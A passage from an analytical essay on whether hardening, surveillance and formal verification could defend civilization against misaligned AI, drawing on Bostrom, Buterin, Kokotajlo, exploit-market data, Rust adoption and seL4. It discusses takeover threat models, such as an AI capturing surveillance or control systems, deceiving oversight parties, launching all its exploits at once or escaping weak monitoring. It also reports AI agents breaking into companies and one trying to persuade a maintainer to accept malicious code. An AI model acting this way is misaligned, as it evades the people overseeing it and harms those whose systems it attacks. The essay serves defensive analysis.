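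These arguments are strongest against the hope that defensive technology will keep the peace between great powers. They apply less well to a misaligned AI, since a hospital that repairs its software doesn't give a rogue AI a new weapon. But some defenses against AI do resemble the walls. Power stations that run without staff would keep supplying electricity during a pandemic, but they would also remove one of an AI's reasons not to start one. Some defenses, especially surveillance, also strengthen whoever controls them.

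*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including relative spending, the amount of damage and the difficulty of an attack. It argues that asking which side has the advantage probably isn't very useful, because the goal is to push the balance further toward defense either way. That is sensible advice for software, but it is riskier for defenses that could free somebody to attack.

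### The expert assessment in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, does not conclude whether AI favors attack or defense. It found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. But it could not establish whether AI had made attacks more common or more severe overall, partly because better detection can also increase the number of recorded attacks. When the report appeared in February, nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. That finding is now out of date because of the break-ins by AI agents that summer.

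The report also gives a rare figure for how many flaws AI can find. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. Even a detection rate that high can leave defenders exposed. If both sides found flaws at that rate in the ten-flaw example, the attacker would still hold a usable one 86% of the time. This calculation doesn't estimate today's balance, because the competition ended in August 2025 and planted flaws may differ from real ones.

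According to the report, the balance between attack and defense depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards AI tools must meet. Attackers can use a tool that often fails, but hospitals and power companies need reliable ones, and the lack of standard quality checks makes it hard for them to adopt AI. Developers can block requests that look like hacking, but attackers can switch to open-weight models, and the blocks also hamper defenders, as they did at Hugging Face.

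The report cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also lists many ways to make society more resilient, from screening DNA orders to keeping backups offline, but finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against threats from AI.

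## Does a vulnerable world need surveillance, or can it be made less vulnerable?

Hardening makes attacks fail. The alternative is to stop attackers before they try, which requires watching people closely enough to see what they are preparing. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case that civilization may need such surveillance. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Once drawn, a ball can't be put back. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

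Nuclear weapons were a gray ball in Bostrom's urn because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Even if Szilard had kept this secret, other physicists would have rediscovered it. A government could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass and batteries, but plenty of glass and batteries would have stayed in circulation. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this "easy nukes" scenario, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live without glass or electricity and face constant police raids.

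Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, or solve problems that require states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

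| Type of vulnerability | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Small groups can cause mass destruction, and some want to | Easy nukes |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something hugely destructive | Nuclear rivals who are safe only if they strike first |
| Type 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
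| Type 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

### Why Bostrom ends up with police and world government

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, and establishing either extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to technological development because it is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it happened. He thinks it makes more sense to slow only the dangerous technologies, as he proposed in 2002, but this may only delay the problem.

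Changing people's motives does surprisingly little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilization if enough people used it. The number needed is between 1 and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). If 10,000 people are willing to use the weapon, devastation is certain. If a campaign against extremism halves their number, the chance of devastation is still about 92%. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to suggest that halving the number of such people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might cut this type of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

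That leaves policing, which has to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be at least 8,000 people today. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would miss eight. If a single success would be catastrophic, as with a pathogen that kills billions, police would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 156,000 to have a 95% chance of stopping them all. To show what this might take, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious.

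Policing within countries does nothing about a state that refuses to take part or has its own reasons to strike first. For those cases, Bostrom wants global governance strong enough to compel states. It could come from a treaty, though his argument also allows for one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution.

Bostrom recommends promoting some defensive technology, such as disease monitoring and better air filters, and accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. He doubts that defense will be enough where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attack keeps its advantage however far technology advances, and his argument for surveillance is strongest in these cases. Defense also covers only the dangers that people have thought of, whereas policing and governance would give a general ability to deal with whatever dangers new inventions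 bring.

### An invention that acts for itself

In Bostrom's typology, people use the invention, and their "diverse motivations" are recognizably human. A misaligned AI is an invention that can itself choose targets, hide, and try another plan when one fails. Bostrom discusses AI mostly in passing. A footnote describes a race to build superintelligence as a real-world version of the Type 2a vulnerability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor.

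Other routes to the same disaster belong elsewhere in the table. Developers might cooperate fully, test an AI for years and still release one whose bad goals the tests missed, which would be a hidden risk of Type 0. If the model then became open-weight, the problem would start to resemble easy nukes.

All of these describe how a dangerous AI gets into the world. Once it is there, preventive policing is hard to apply to it. A system that watches people can catch a human helper mixing chemicals, but it can't put a tag on a program running on hijacked servers. The Panopticon also depends on AI to decide what counts as suspicious. An AI that controlled that software could ignore its own helpers and report its opponents.

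### Armor the sheep or hunt the wolves?

This danger is central to Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to the AI 2027 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of the scenario's endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everybody else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

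He wants defense to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Hunting down every attacker takes a hegemon, a power strong enough to monitor the whole world. Without one, states run into a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others feel less safe. Even if a hegemon existed, a powerful AI could take over its systems of control and use them to attack.

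Buterin and Bostrom agree more about the need for a hegemon than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom pairs policing with global governance because policing alone leaves states free to refuse. He reports that the Cold War powers spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arsenals and achieved only limited disarmament after decades of trying. He takes this as a reason to start building global institutions early, but it is at least as good a reason not to rely on them arriving in time.

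Buterin's worry about capture is the stronger one when the threat is a misaligned AI. Bostrom suggests limiting abuse by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of a surveillance system. This could restrain a corrupt official, but it would fail against an AI that had hacked or deceived all the parties. Armor has no central control room to capture, if people build it that way. Buterin also sets conditions: local authorities who aren't all the AI's puppets must run physical security, the AI must not be able to disable every region's defenses at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to resist. If governments got lazy and all depended on one company, Palantir, as he warns they might, their armor would have much the same weakness as the Panopticon.

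In comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo replied that he would also rather protect potential victims than hunt down attackers, but he thinks that sometimes there is no choice. His example is murder, which societies deal with by hunting down murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He would decide case by case, and he thinks protection is not enough against superintelligence. He argues that weaker AIs can perhaps be misaligned without disaster, but that the most powerful ones at any given time must be aligned.

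The murder comparison is a better argument for having police in general than for using police to prevent a takeover. Well-run countries still have murders, as Bostrom points out, and they survive because each murder kills few people, but a takeover has to succeed only once. Police are also usually stronger than the murderer, which nobody could assume about officers pursuing a superintelligence. This second difference helps Kokotajlo's broader point, because if only another very capable AI could hunt down a superintelligence, people would need at least one such AI that they could trust.

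Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that it is a mistake to build one AI hegemon and hope it is aligned. He prefers that countries coordinate AI development, on the model of the UN Security Council. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, objected that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto whatever threatens its interests, and that two of them, the United States and China, are the countries racing to build the technology.

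Bostrom's examples suggest how defensive technology and policing could complement each other. He compares his "easy nukes" scenario with one in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small bomb, and thinks civilization might withstand the second. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. The danger thus depends on how hard an attack is and how much damage it does. Defensive technology can make attacks harder and less damaging, and each improvement lets policing be less perfect. Where it can't much reduce the damage from a single successful attack, as may be true of some pathogens, the case for controlling access to the means of attack is hard to avoid.

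### Harmless inventions and angry people

David Manheim argues that there is a further way for the world to be vulnerable, one that needs no black ball. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, he proposes that harmless inventions can pile up until civilization depends on so many connected systems that some shock brings them all down. If a system needs every one of its N components, and component i fails independently with probability F_i, the whole fails with probability

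1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2) … (1 − F_N)

If a system needs all 100 of its components to work, and each independently fails 1% of the time, the system fails 63% of the time. A family farm once needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and it could borrow from its neighbors. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, which can fail for thousands of farms at once. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

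Manheim expects companies to spend too little on resilience, because a company can't lose more than its own value, however much damage its failure does to others. Moderate spending can make the eventual collapse worse, because it makes failures rarer and people then build more on top of a weak system before it breaks. Preventive policing and better motives don't reduce this risk, since a collapse doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Resilient technology, global governance and limits on technological development would reduce it.

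His strong claim, that collapse approaches certainty if development continues indefinitely, depends on several assumptions all being true, including that failures spread from one system to the next and that people can't go back to simpler methods. He finds each assumption plausible but thinks the risk is probably not critical yet. The weaker claim matters more for hardening. The "blitz" described earlier is easier for an AI to carry out if power, finance and communications share one supplier. Defenses can add to the problem too, because if every hospital relies on the same security product, a flaw in it exposes them all.

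The astronomer Milan Ćirković criticizes the hypothesis on different grounds in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that oppression creates some of the apocalyptic residual, which Bostrom treats as more or less given. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance that drifts toward totalitarianism could radicalize more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

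A novel is weak evidence for this, and Bostrom's arithmetic also limits how much it matters. If halving the number of would-be destroyers barely lowers the risk, doubling it barely raises the risk, so surveillance would have to multiply that number many times over to defeat its own purpose. The effect could matter more if the threat is a rogue AI that needs human helpers, because people who hate their government might agree to work for its enemy.

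Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who calls this impossible. But a good map of the most destructive inventions would be very useful to the people it is meant to stop, or to a misaligned AI. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk in this way.

### What each path costs in freedom

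Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show a better way. He makes no overall judgment, and claims only to have found one more reason in favor of stronger policing and governance. Because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, he considers building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it's risky even if nobody intends to use it. He argues that a system built carefully in calm times might preempt a worse one built in a panic. That could happen, but he gives no example. A dormant system that could locate every opponent would also be very valuable to a misaligned AI.

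Defensive technology can restrict people too. An air filter collects no information about anyone, but a sensor that detects infections creates health records that employers or police may want. Bostrom's more modest proposals include background checks for laboratory staff, licenses for amateur biologists, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. These measures are far milder than the Panopticon, but somebody still decides who gets permission. In the podcast *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), Buterin discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. Software that checks messages for scams on the owner's phone can meet that standard, but not if it reports to a government ministry.

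Spreading power has its own risks. Buterin wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, and he thinks defense is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead. He therefore considers blanket hostility to open-weight models risky, and Kokotajlo agrees. But the apocalyptic residual can run open-weight models too. The plan also assumes that somebody knows how to make an AI loyal, and Kokotajlo points out that nobody ever learns this in the scenario's bad ending.

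Besides defensive technology, Buterin considers a treaty on the most advanced hardware, which he thinks is probably part of the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI development. He warns that militaries will push for exemptions. Inspecting a limited number of data centers would intrude far less on ordinary people's privacy than recording everything they do. But inspections work only as long as a dangerous AI needs rare machines. If one could run on a home computer, the necessary chips would be as common as the glass in Bostrom's story, and inspectors would have to watch everybody.

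## Has hardening software worked so far?

Attackers rarely publish their failures, so nobody can count the attacks better security has stopped. Researchers look for indirect signs instead. If hardening works, exploits should become more expensive to buy, and new software should contain fewer of the flaws its makers set out to prevent.

### Who buys exploits

A software maker may pay researchers a bounty for reporting a flaw, then fix it. Brokers usually pay more, because their customers want the flaw to stay secret and usable. Stephen Sims, who sells exploits himself, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs* that these customers are typically governments. The seller must keep the flaw secret and may wait six months for the money. Spyware companies also buy exploits, and criminals trade cheaper ones on forums.

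Exploit brokers kept their prices private until November 2015, when Zerodium published a list, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. The next year, Zerodium tripled its top price for an iPhone exploit to $1.5 million, according to Reisinger (2016), in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*. In January 2019 it offered $2 million for a "zero-click" exploit, which takes over a phone without the owner touching anything. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, raised its top price from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Crowdfense offered the $9 million for an attack delivered by text message, and up to $7 million for other iPhone exploits.

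Apple also raised its own maximum bounty, from $200,000 in its first program in 2016 (Fortune, 2016) to $2 million in 2025.

Crowdfense's research director says in a post by the reporter Franceschi-Bicchierai that phone makers' defenses have made hacking phones more complicated and time-consuming, and that prices reflect this. His claim is plausible because a single flaw might once have been enough to take over a phone, but attackers now generally need a chain of several, as CPO Magazine notes.

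Comparing products at one moment gives better evidence than comparing prices over time, because the buyer is the same. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected Crowdfense's advertised prices as of early 2026:

| What the exploit takes over | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, zero-click | $5 million |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
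| Windows computer, zero-click | $1 million |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear home router | $50,000 |

An exploit for a firewall that guards a whole company's network costs at most a fiftieth as much as an iPhone exploit. TrendAI considers exploits for such equipment badly underpriced for the access they give, which makes them attractive to government hackers. Phone makers have spent heavily on security for years, and if that spending worked, one would expect a price gap like this.

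The gap also shows how little the success on phones protects everything else. The high price of phone exploits hasn't noticeably reduced the total number of zero-days that attackers use. Google's researchers counted 90 in 2025, compared with a record 100 in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. Nearly half of the 90 were in business technology, increasingly in security and network equipment.

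### What prices can't show

Exploit prices can rise because exploits are harder to make or because more people want them. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* reprints a report that gives both reasons for Zerodium's 2019 price increase. Experts in Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* disagree about which matters more. In 2023, a Russian broker called Operation Zero offered $20 million for phone exploits, and 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* named both better security and the war in Ukraine as causes.

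Demand probably also explains part of the gap between phones and firewalls, since a phone holds its owner's messages and location. But demand is unlikely to explain all of it if TrendAI is right about how valuable access through a firewall is.

Advertised prices are also weak evidence of what exploits sell for, since anyone can advertise. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price evidence by reliability and puts brokers' public offers near the bottom. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) describes a company that advertised million-dollar payouts and was run by two convicted felons with a history of fake intelligence firms.

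One exploit sale is well documented because the seller was prosecuted. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defense contractor, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. His contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. SecurityWeek identifies the buyer as Operation Zero, the broker with the $20 million offer.

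*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) contrasts that offer with the roughly $162,000 that Williams received per exploit. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Williams sold stolen components and the offer was for complete attacks. Still, it is a good reason not to treat $20 million as the going rate. Advertised prices can also be too low. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive told reporters his competitors probably pay more than their outdated price lists suggest.

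### Prices since AI learned to find flaws

AI has made at least part of an exploit maker's work much cheaper. The security company Xint had several publicly available models look for a serious flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that an older model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw, and that by September 2026 a newer one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and the test covered only one flaw, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

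Exploit prices have not visibly changed. A May 2026 copy of Crowdfense's price list, described by ForkLog, still showed payouts of up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits. This is weak evidence, since brokers can leave their lists unchanged for years. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) reports that BI.ZONE, a Russian security company that monitors criminal forums, also found steady prices there in August. Exploits for known flaws in web software cost $500 to $10,000, and zero-days for business equipment started at $50,000.

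BI.ZONE's explanation is that well-known AI tools can't yet write a finished exploit, so criminals still have to buy from specialists. That may be true of the tools most criminals have, but it is doubtful for the best models, given what AI agents did at Hugging Face in July. Sellers have also been moving from forums to private channels, where BI.ZONE sees less of the trade.

Even a clear fall in exploit prices would be hard to interpret. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, argues that an exploit for heavily examined software is now worth less because an AI may soon find the same flaw and the maker will fix it. She calls such an exploit a "half-day". Suppose a government will pay $100,000 for each month of secret access to a phone. If exploits lasted five months instead of 20, the price of each would fall from $2 million to $500,000, but a year of access would still cost $1.2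 million. Prices could also fall that far because exploits had become easy to make, which would be bad for defenders.

The cost of keeping access over time would be a better measure than the price of an exploit. Ellis stresses that each software update can break an exploit, so its owner has to keep repairing it. His example is a $7 million exploit that needs another $200,000 of work every month.

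It isn't clear that exploits are expiring much faster, at least on criminal forums. BI.ZONE examined zero-day advertisements from January to October 2026 and could check 70% of them against public records. By November, 77% of the ads it could check still matched no published flaw, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Nearly half of the unmatched exploits had been on sale since the first half of the year. Some sellers may have been lying about what they had.

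### Memory errors and how a language prevents them

Counting flaws in software avoids most of these problems. The best counts are of memory errors, which ThreatDown describes as usually more severe than other flaws and more likely to be exploited.

Much of the world's system software is written in C and C++, where programmers have to make sure that a program touches only the memory it has reserved for its data. A buffer overflow happens when a program copies, say, 150 characters into space reserved for 100 without checking the length, so the last 50 overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. In a use-after-free error, a program gives back a piece of memory but later uses it anyway, although it may by then hold something else. An attacker who controls the misplaced data can sometimes change what the program runs next and so take over the program.

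Memory-safe languages such as Rust take this job away from the programmer. In Rust, every piece of data has a single owner within the program, and Rust frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. The compiler, which turns written code into a working program, rejects code that might use the data after that. Rust also checks lengths while the program runs and stops the program before it reads or writes past the end of its data. The program may crash, but the attacker doesn't gain control of it.

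These rules are too strict for some tasks, such as communicating directly with hardware. Rust therefore lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", where they can do things that the compiler cannot check.

### Android since 2019

Google began writing parts of its Android phone system in Rust instead of C and C++. In 2019, memory errors made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time.

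Growth in other flaws alone can't plausibly explain such a large drop in the share of memory errors. Suppose Android had 70 memory errors and 30 other flaws in 2019. If the number of other flaws stayed at 30 and memory errors fell to 20% of the total, there would be only seven or eight memory errors. If other flaws doubled to 60, there would be 15 memory errors, still a fall of nearly 80%.

Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. If a system has 1,000 memory errors, and people fix 20% each year while new code adds 200, the total stays at 1,000. If all new code is memory-safe and adds almost no errors, the total falls to 800 after one year and about 330 after five, without anyone rewriting the old code. Android's developers still write some new code in C++, and 2025 was the first year in which Android gained slightly more new Rust than new C++.

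Google found one potential memory error in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with its historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One error is a small sample, and researchers have had less time to examine the newer code. But even if the Rust code contained 19 more errors, its rate would be 4 per million, about 250 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

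The result also eases a common worry about unsafe blocks, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C++, they would contain about 200 memory errors.

The one error Google found was a buffer overflow in unsafe code for handling images, and Google fixed it before any public release. A separate defense would have made it useless to attackers anyway. Android's memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs, surrounds some pieces of memory with zones that programs can't access, so an overflow into them causes a crash, but not every Android phone maker uses this allocator.

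Rust has also made development faster. Google's programmers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and reviewing Rust code takes about 25% less time. This may be partly because teams choose Rust for work that suits it, though Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers. If other companies see the same benefit, they have a reason to adopt Rust even if they care little about security.

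### Apple's memory tags

Apple has built a defense into its chips that also protects code written in unsafe languages. *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system, introduced with the iPhone 17, that attaches a secret tag to each piece of memory. A program can use that memory only with the matching tag. Neighboring pieces have different tags, so the chip blocks an overflow from one into the next. The system also changes the tag when it reuses memory, so the chip blocks access with the old tag. If the tags don't match, the system can shut the program down.

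Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild sophisticated attacks that had worked against earlier iPhones. It failed every time, even when it swapped in new flaws. Mark Dowd, a veteran exploit developer whom Ellis paraphrases, objects in general to tests against old attacks. Attackers choose a method that works against the defenses they expect, so blocking an old method doesn't show that the defenses would have stopped them. Apple anticipated this objection and also tested recent flaws it thought most likely to get through. That makes its result more convincing, though the result still comes from the company that sells the phones.

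In 2026, the security firm Calif got past the same protection on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Calif reports in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* that its exploit started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of the computer. The exploit used two flaws, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped find them and develop the exploit.

Calif's attacker had a much easier starting point than spyware makers do, because it could already run programs on the computer, while spyware has to get into the phone first. But Apple spent five years on its defense, and experts using an AI defeated part of it within months of its release.

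### What is left when memory errors are gone

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors, and Rust has no special protection against most of these. A program without memory errors can still fail to check whether a customer is allowed to open someone else's file. Such logic errors are valuable to attackers. Many websites run on WordPress, which is mostly written in PHP, a language that manages memory automatically. WordPress still accounted for 15% of the zero-day advertisements that BI.ZONE examined.

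Attackers can also work without software flaws, using methods that Rust would not prevent. Ellis cites an investigation of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor that charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. The customer had no reason to care how i-Soon got the emails. Ellis also notes that attackers started with stolen credentials in 16% of the break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated for its 2025 report. Anthropic's models got into real companies through weak passwords, and the agent in AISI's test tried to talk a maintainer into accepting malicious code.

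The Williams case shows that even a well-funded exploit maker can lose its products to an employee. Hardening makes exploits more expensive to develop but not harder to steal. A rogue AI that broke into a broker's computers could take, in a single theft, exploits that cost millions of dollars to develop.

### Converting the old code

Old C and C++ code will remain in use for decades unless somebody replaces it. Programmers have mostly replaced small parts that are especially exposed to attack. In Google's Chromium browser project, for example, they have written Rust versions of the components that read PNG images and web fonts, since any website can send a browser a malicious file.

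Two plans aim to convert C code to Rust on a much larger scale. TRACTOR, a DARPA program, funds research on automating the translation. The Great Refactor, a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would use AI to convert widely used open-source software. The conversion is difficult partly because C code doesn't specify which part of a program owns each piece of data. A converter has to infer this or fall back on unsafe blocks, which give up much of the benefit. The new program also has to behave like the old one, including in odd cases that other software depends on. Tests can catch many differences, and a formal proof could in principle rule them out.

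Ellis claims that software makers who once needed two years to move to memory-safe code now do it in months with AI. That would make the large plans much more realistic. But Android's results come mainly from new code that people chose to write in Rust, so they don't show how secure automatically converted code would be.

### Would the same defenses slow an AI?

Exploit prices are least informative about AI attackers. An exploit can cost $7 million because few people can develop one, but an AI with that skill would mainly have to pay for computing time. Human buyers also use their best exploits sparingly, because each use risks revealing the flaw. An AI attempting the "blitz" described earlier could use all its exploits at once, since it would not need them afterwards.

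Memory safety should carry over better, because even a highly skilled attacker can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. In the earlier ten-flaw example, with each side finding half the flaws, a safer language that prevented nine of the ten would cut the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw from 94% to 25%. Defenses like Apple's tags leave the flaws in place but make them harder to exploit. They are still worth having, but an AI that can try thousands of approaches will probably get past them sooner than a human team would.

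The benefit also depends on which software people have improved. An AI would have little reason to start with a new iPhone if a router with decades-old code gave it access to the same network. And the old code in Android is safer partly because people have spent years finding its flaws, but an AI that searches differently may find the ones they missed.

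## Can mathematical proof make critical software safe from a superhuman attacker?

Memory-safe languages rule out one class of flaws. Formal verification can rule out every flaw that would make a program break a precisely stated rule. Someone proves that the program follows the rule for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof.

### Proving that a balance never goes negative

Suppose a bank uses this one-line program for withdrawals:

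withdraw(balance, amount) = balance − amount if amount ≤ balance, and otherwise balance

The program subtracts the amount if the account holds enough money, and otherwise leaves the balance alone. The bank wants a guarantee that no withdrawal can push an account below zero. The first step is to write this as a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do:

For all whole numbers balance and amount, if balance ≥ 0, then withdraw(balance, amount) ≥ 0

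The proof has two cases. If the amount is at most the balance, the program returns balance − amount, which is at least zero. If the amount is larger, the program returns the old balance, which was already at least zero. These two cases cover every possible amount, so the statement is true.

A programmer then writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. Finding the proof is the hard part, and the checker doesn't have to do it. In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly called Coq), the programmer spells out the argument in some detail. In Dafny, and in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the programmer adds hints and an automatic solver works out the rest.

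Testing can't give the same assurance. If the balance and the amount are both 64-bit numbers, there are about 3 × 10^38 combinations, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

### Why skill doesn't help against a valid proof

A skilled attacker finds inputs that nobody else thought of. A proof that a program never lets an account be overdrawn covers every possible input, including those, so neither a beginner nor a superintelligence can overdraw the account.

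Most defenses are weaker against more capable attackers. Monitoring might catch nine out of ten human hackers but hardly ever catch a much more capable AI, so it helps least against the AIs that matter most for the containment ceiling. If a route to takeover has to pass through a program with a valid proof, more capability doesn't open that route. The AI has to find another route or attack something the proof assumes, such as the hardware.

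### The seL4 kernel

The best-known test of this idea on a substantial program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can expose everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Their proof assumes that the programs running on the kernel could do anything, so it covers malicious ones.

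Klein and colleagues described the kernel in three layers. The top layer is an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does, but not how. Below it is a more detailed specification, and below that is the C code. They proved that each lower layer behaves only in ways that the layer above permits. Many properties proved about the short top layer therefore also hold for the C code.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives instructions directly to the processor. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, because the original proof left out the code that starts the system. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C.

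Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools, and Klein and colleagues expected that proving a similar kernel would take about six. Even at that lower rate, proving a million lines of code would take 800 person-years, and Linux has tens of millions of lines.

Verifying the kernel's C code uncovered 144 defects, many of them simple mistakes such as typos. Student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another processor had found another 16 before the verification began in earnest.

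Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. One small feature took a day to design and write, and less than a week of work to verify. A set of larger features took several person-months to build and one and a half to two person-years to verify. A company that updates its product every week could not do this unless proofs took much less effort.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes later proofs of security properties that matter more directly to an attacker. Under a suitable access policy, a program on seL4 can't change data without permission or gain new permissions later. With stricter settings, it also can't read other programs' data without permission. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, and nobody has found a violation of a proved property since 2009. That is the project's own claim, but the code and proofs are public,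 so anyone who found a violation could show it.

### A compiler and a helicopter

CompCert is a verified compiler for C. An ordinary compiler can introduce an error into a correct program while translating it for the processor, and CompCert's proof rules this out for the parts of the compiler it covers. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

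DARPA's HACMS program tested verified software against a "red team" of professional hackers. At the start, the team easily took remote control of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Researchers and Boeing engineers then rebuilt the most important software and ran it on seL4 to separate critical programs from the rest. They rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

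The red team got six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The defenders then gave it full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, as if it had already broken in there, but it couldn't get out of that part. In 2017, the red team attacked again during a flight with people on board, and the helicopter kept flying normally. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team had the source code and took part in design meetings, so the defense didn't depend on secrecy.

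Six weeks of testing by human professionals can't show how the helicopter would fare against a superhuman attacker. Any argument that it would be safe has to come from the proofs, and much of its software had none. The camera, for example, still ran on ordinary Linux, which the engineers expected to have flaws. The test is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a small verified core can confine an attacker who has broken into the unverified software around it. This makes proof more practical, since nobody has to verify all of Linux.

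### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

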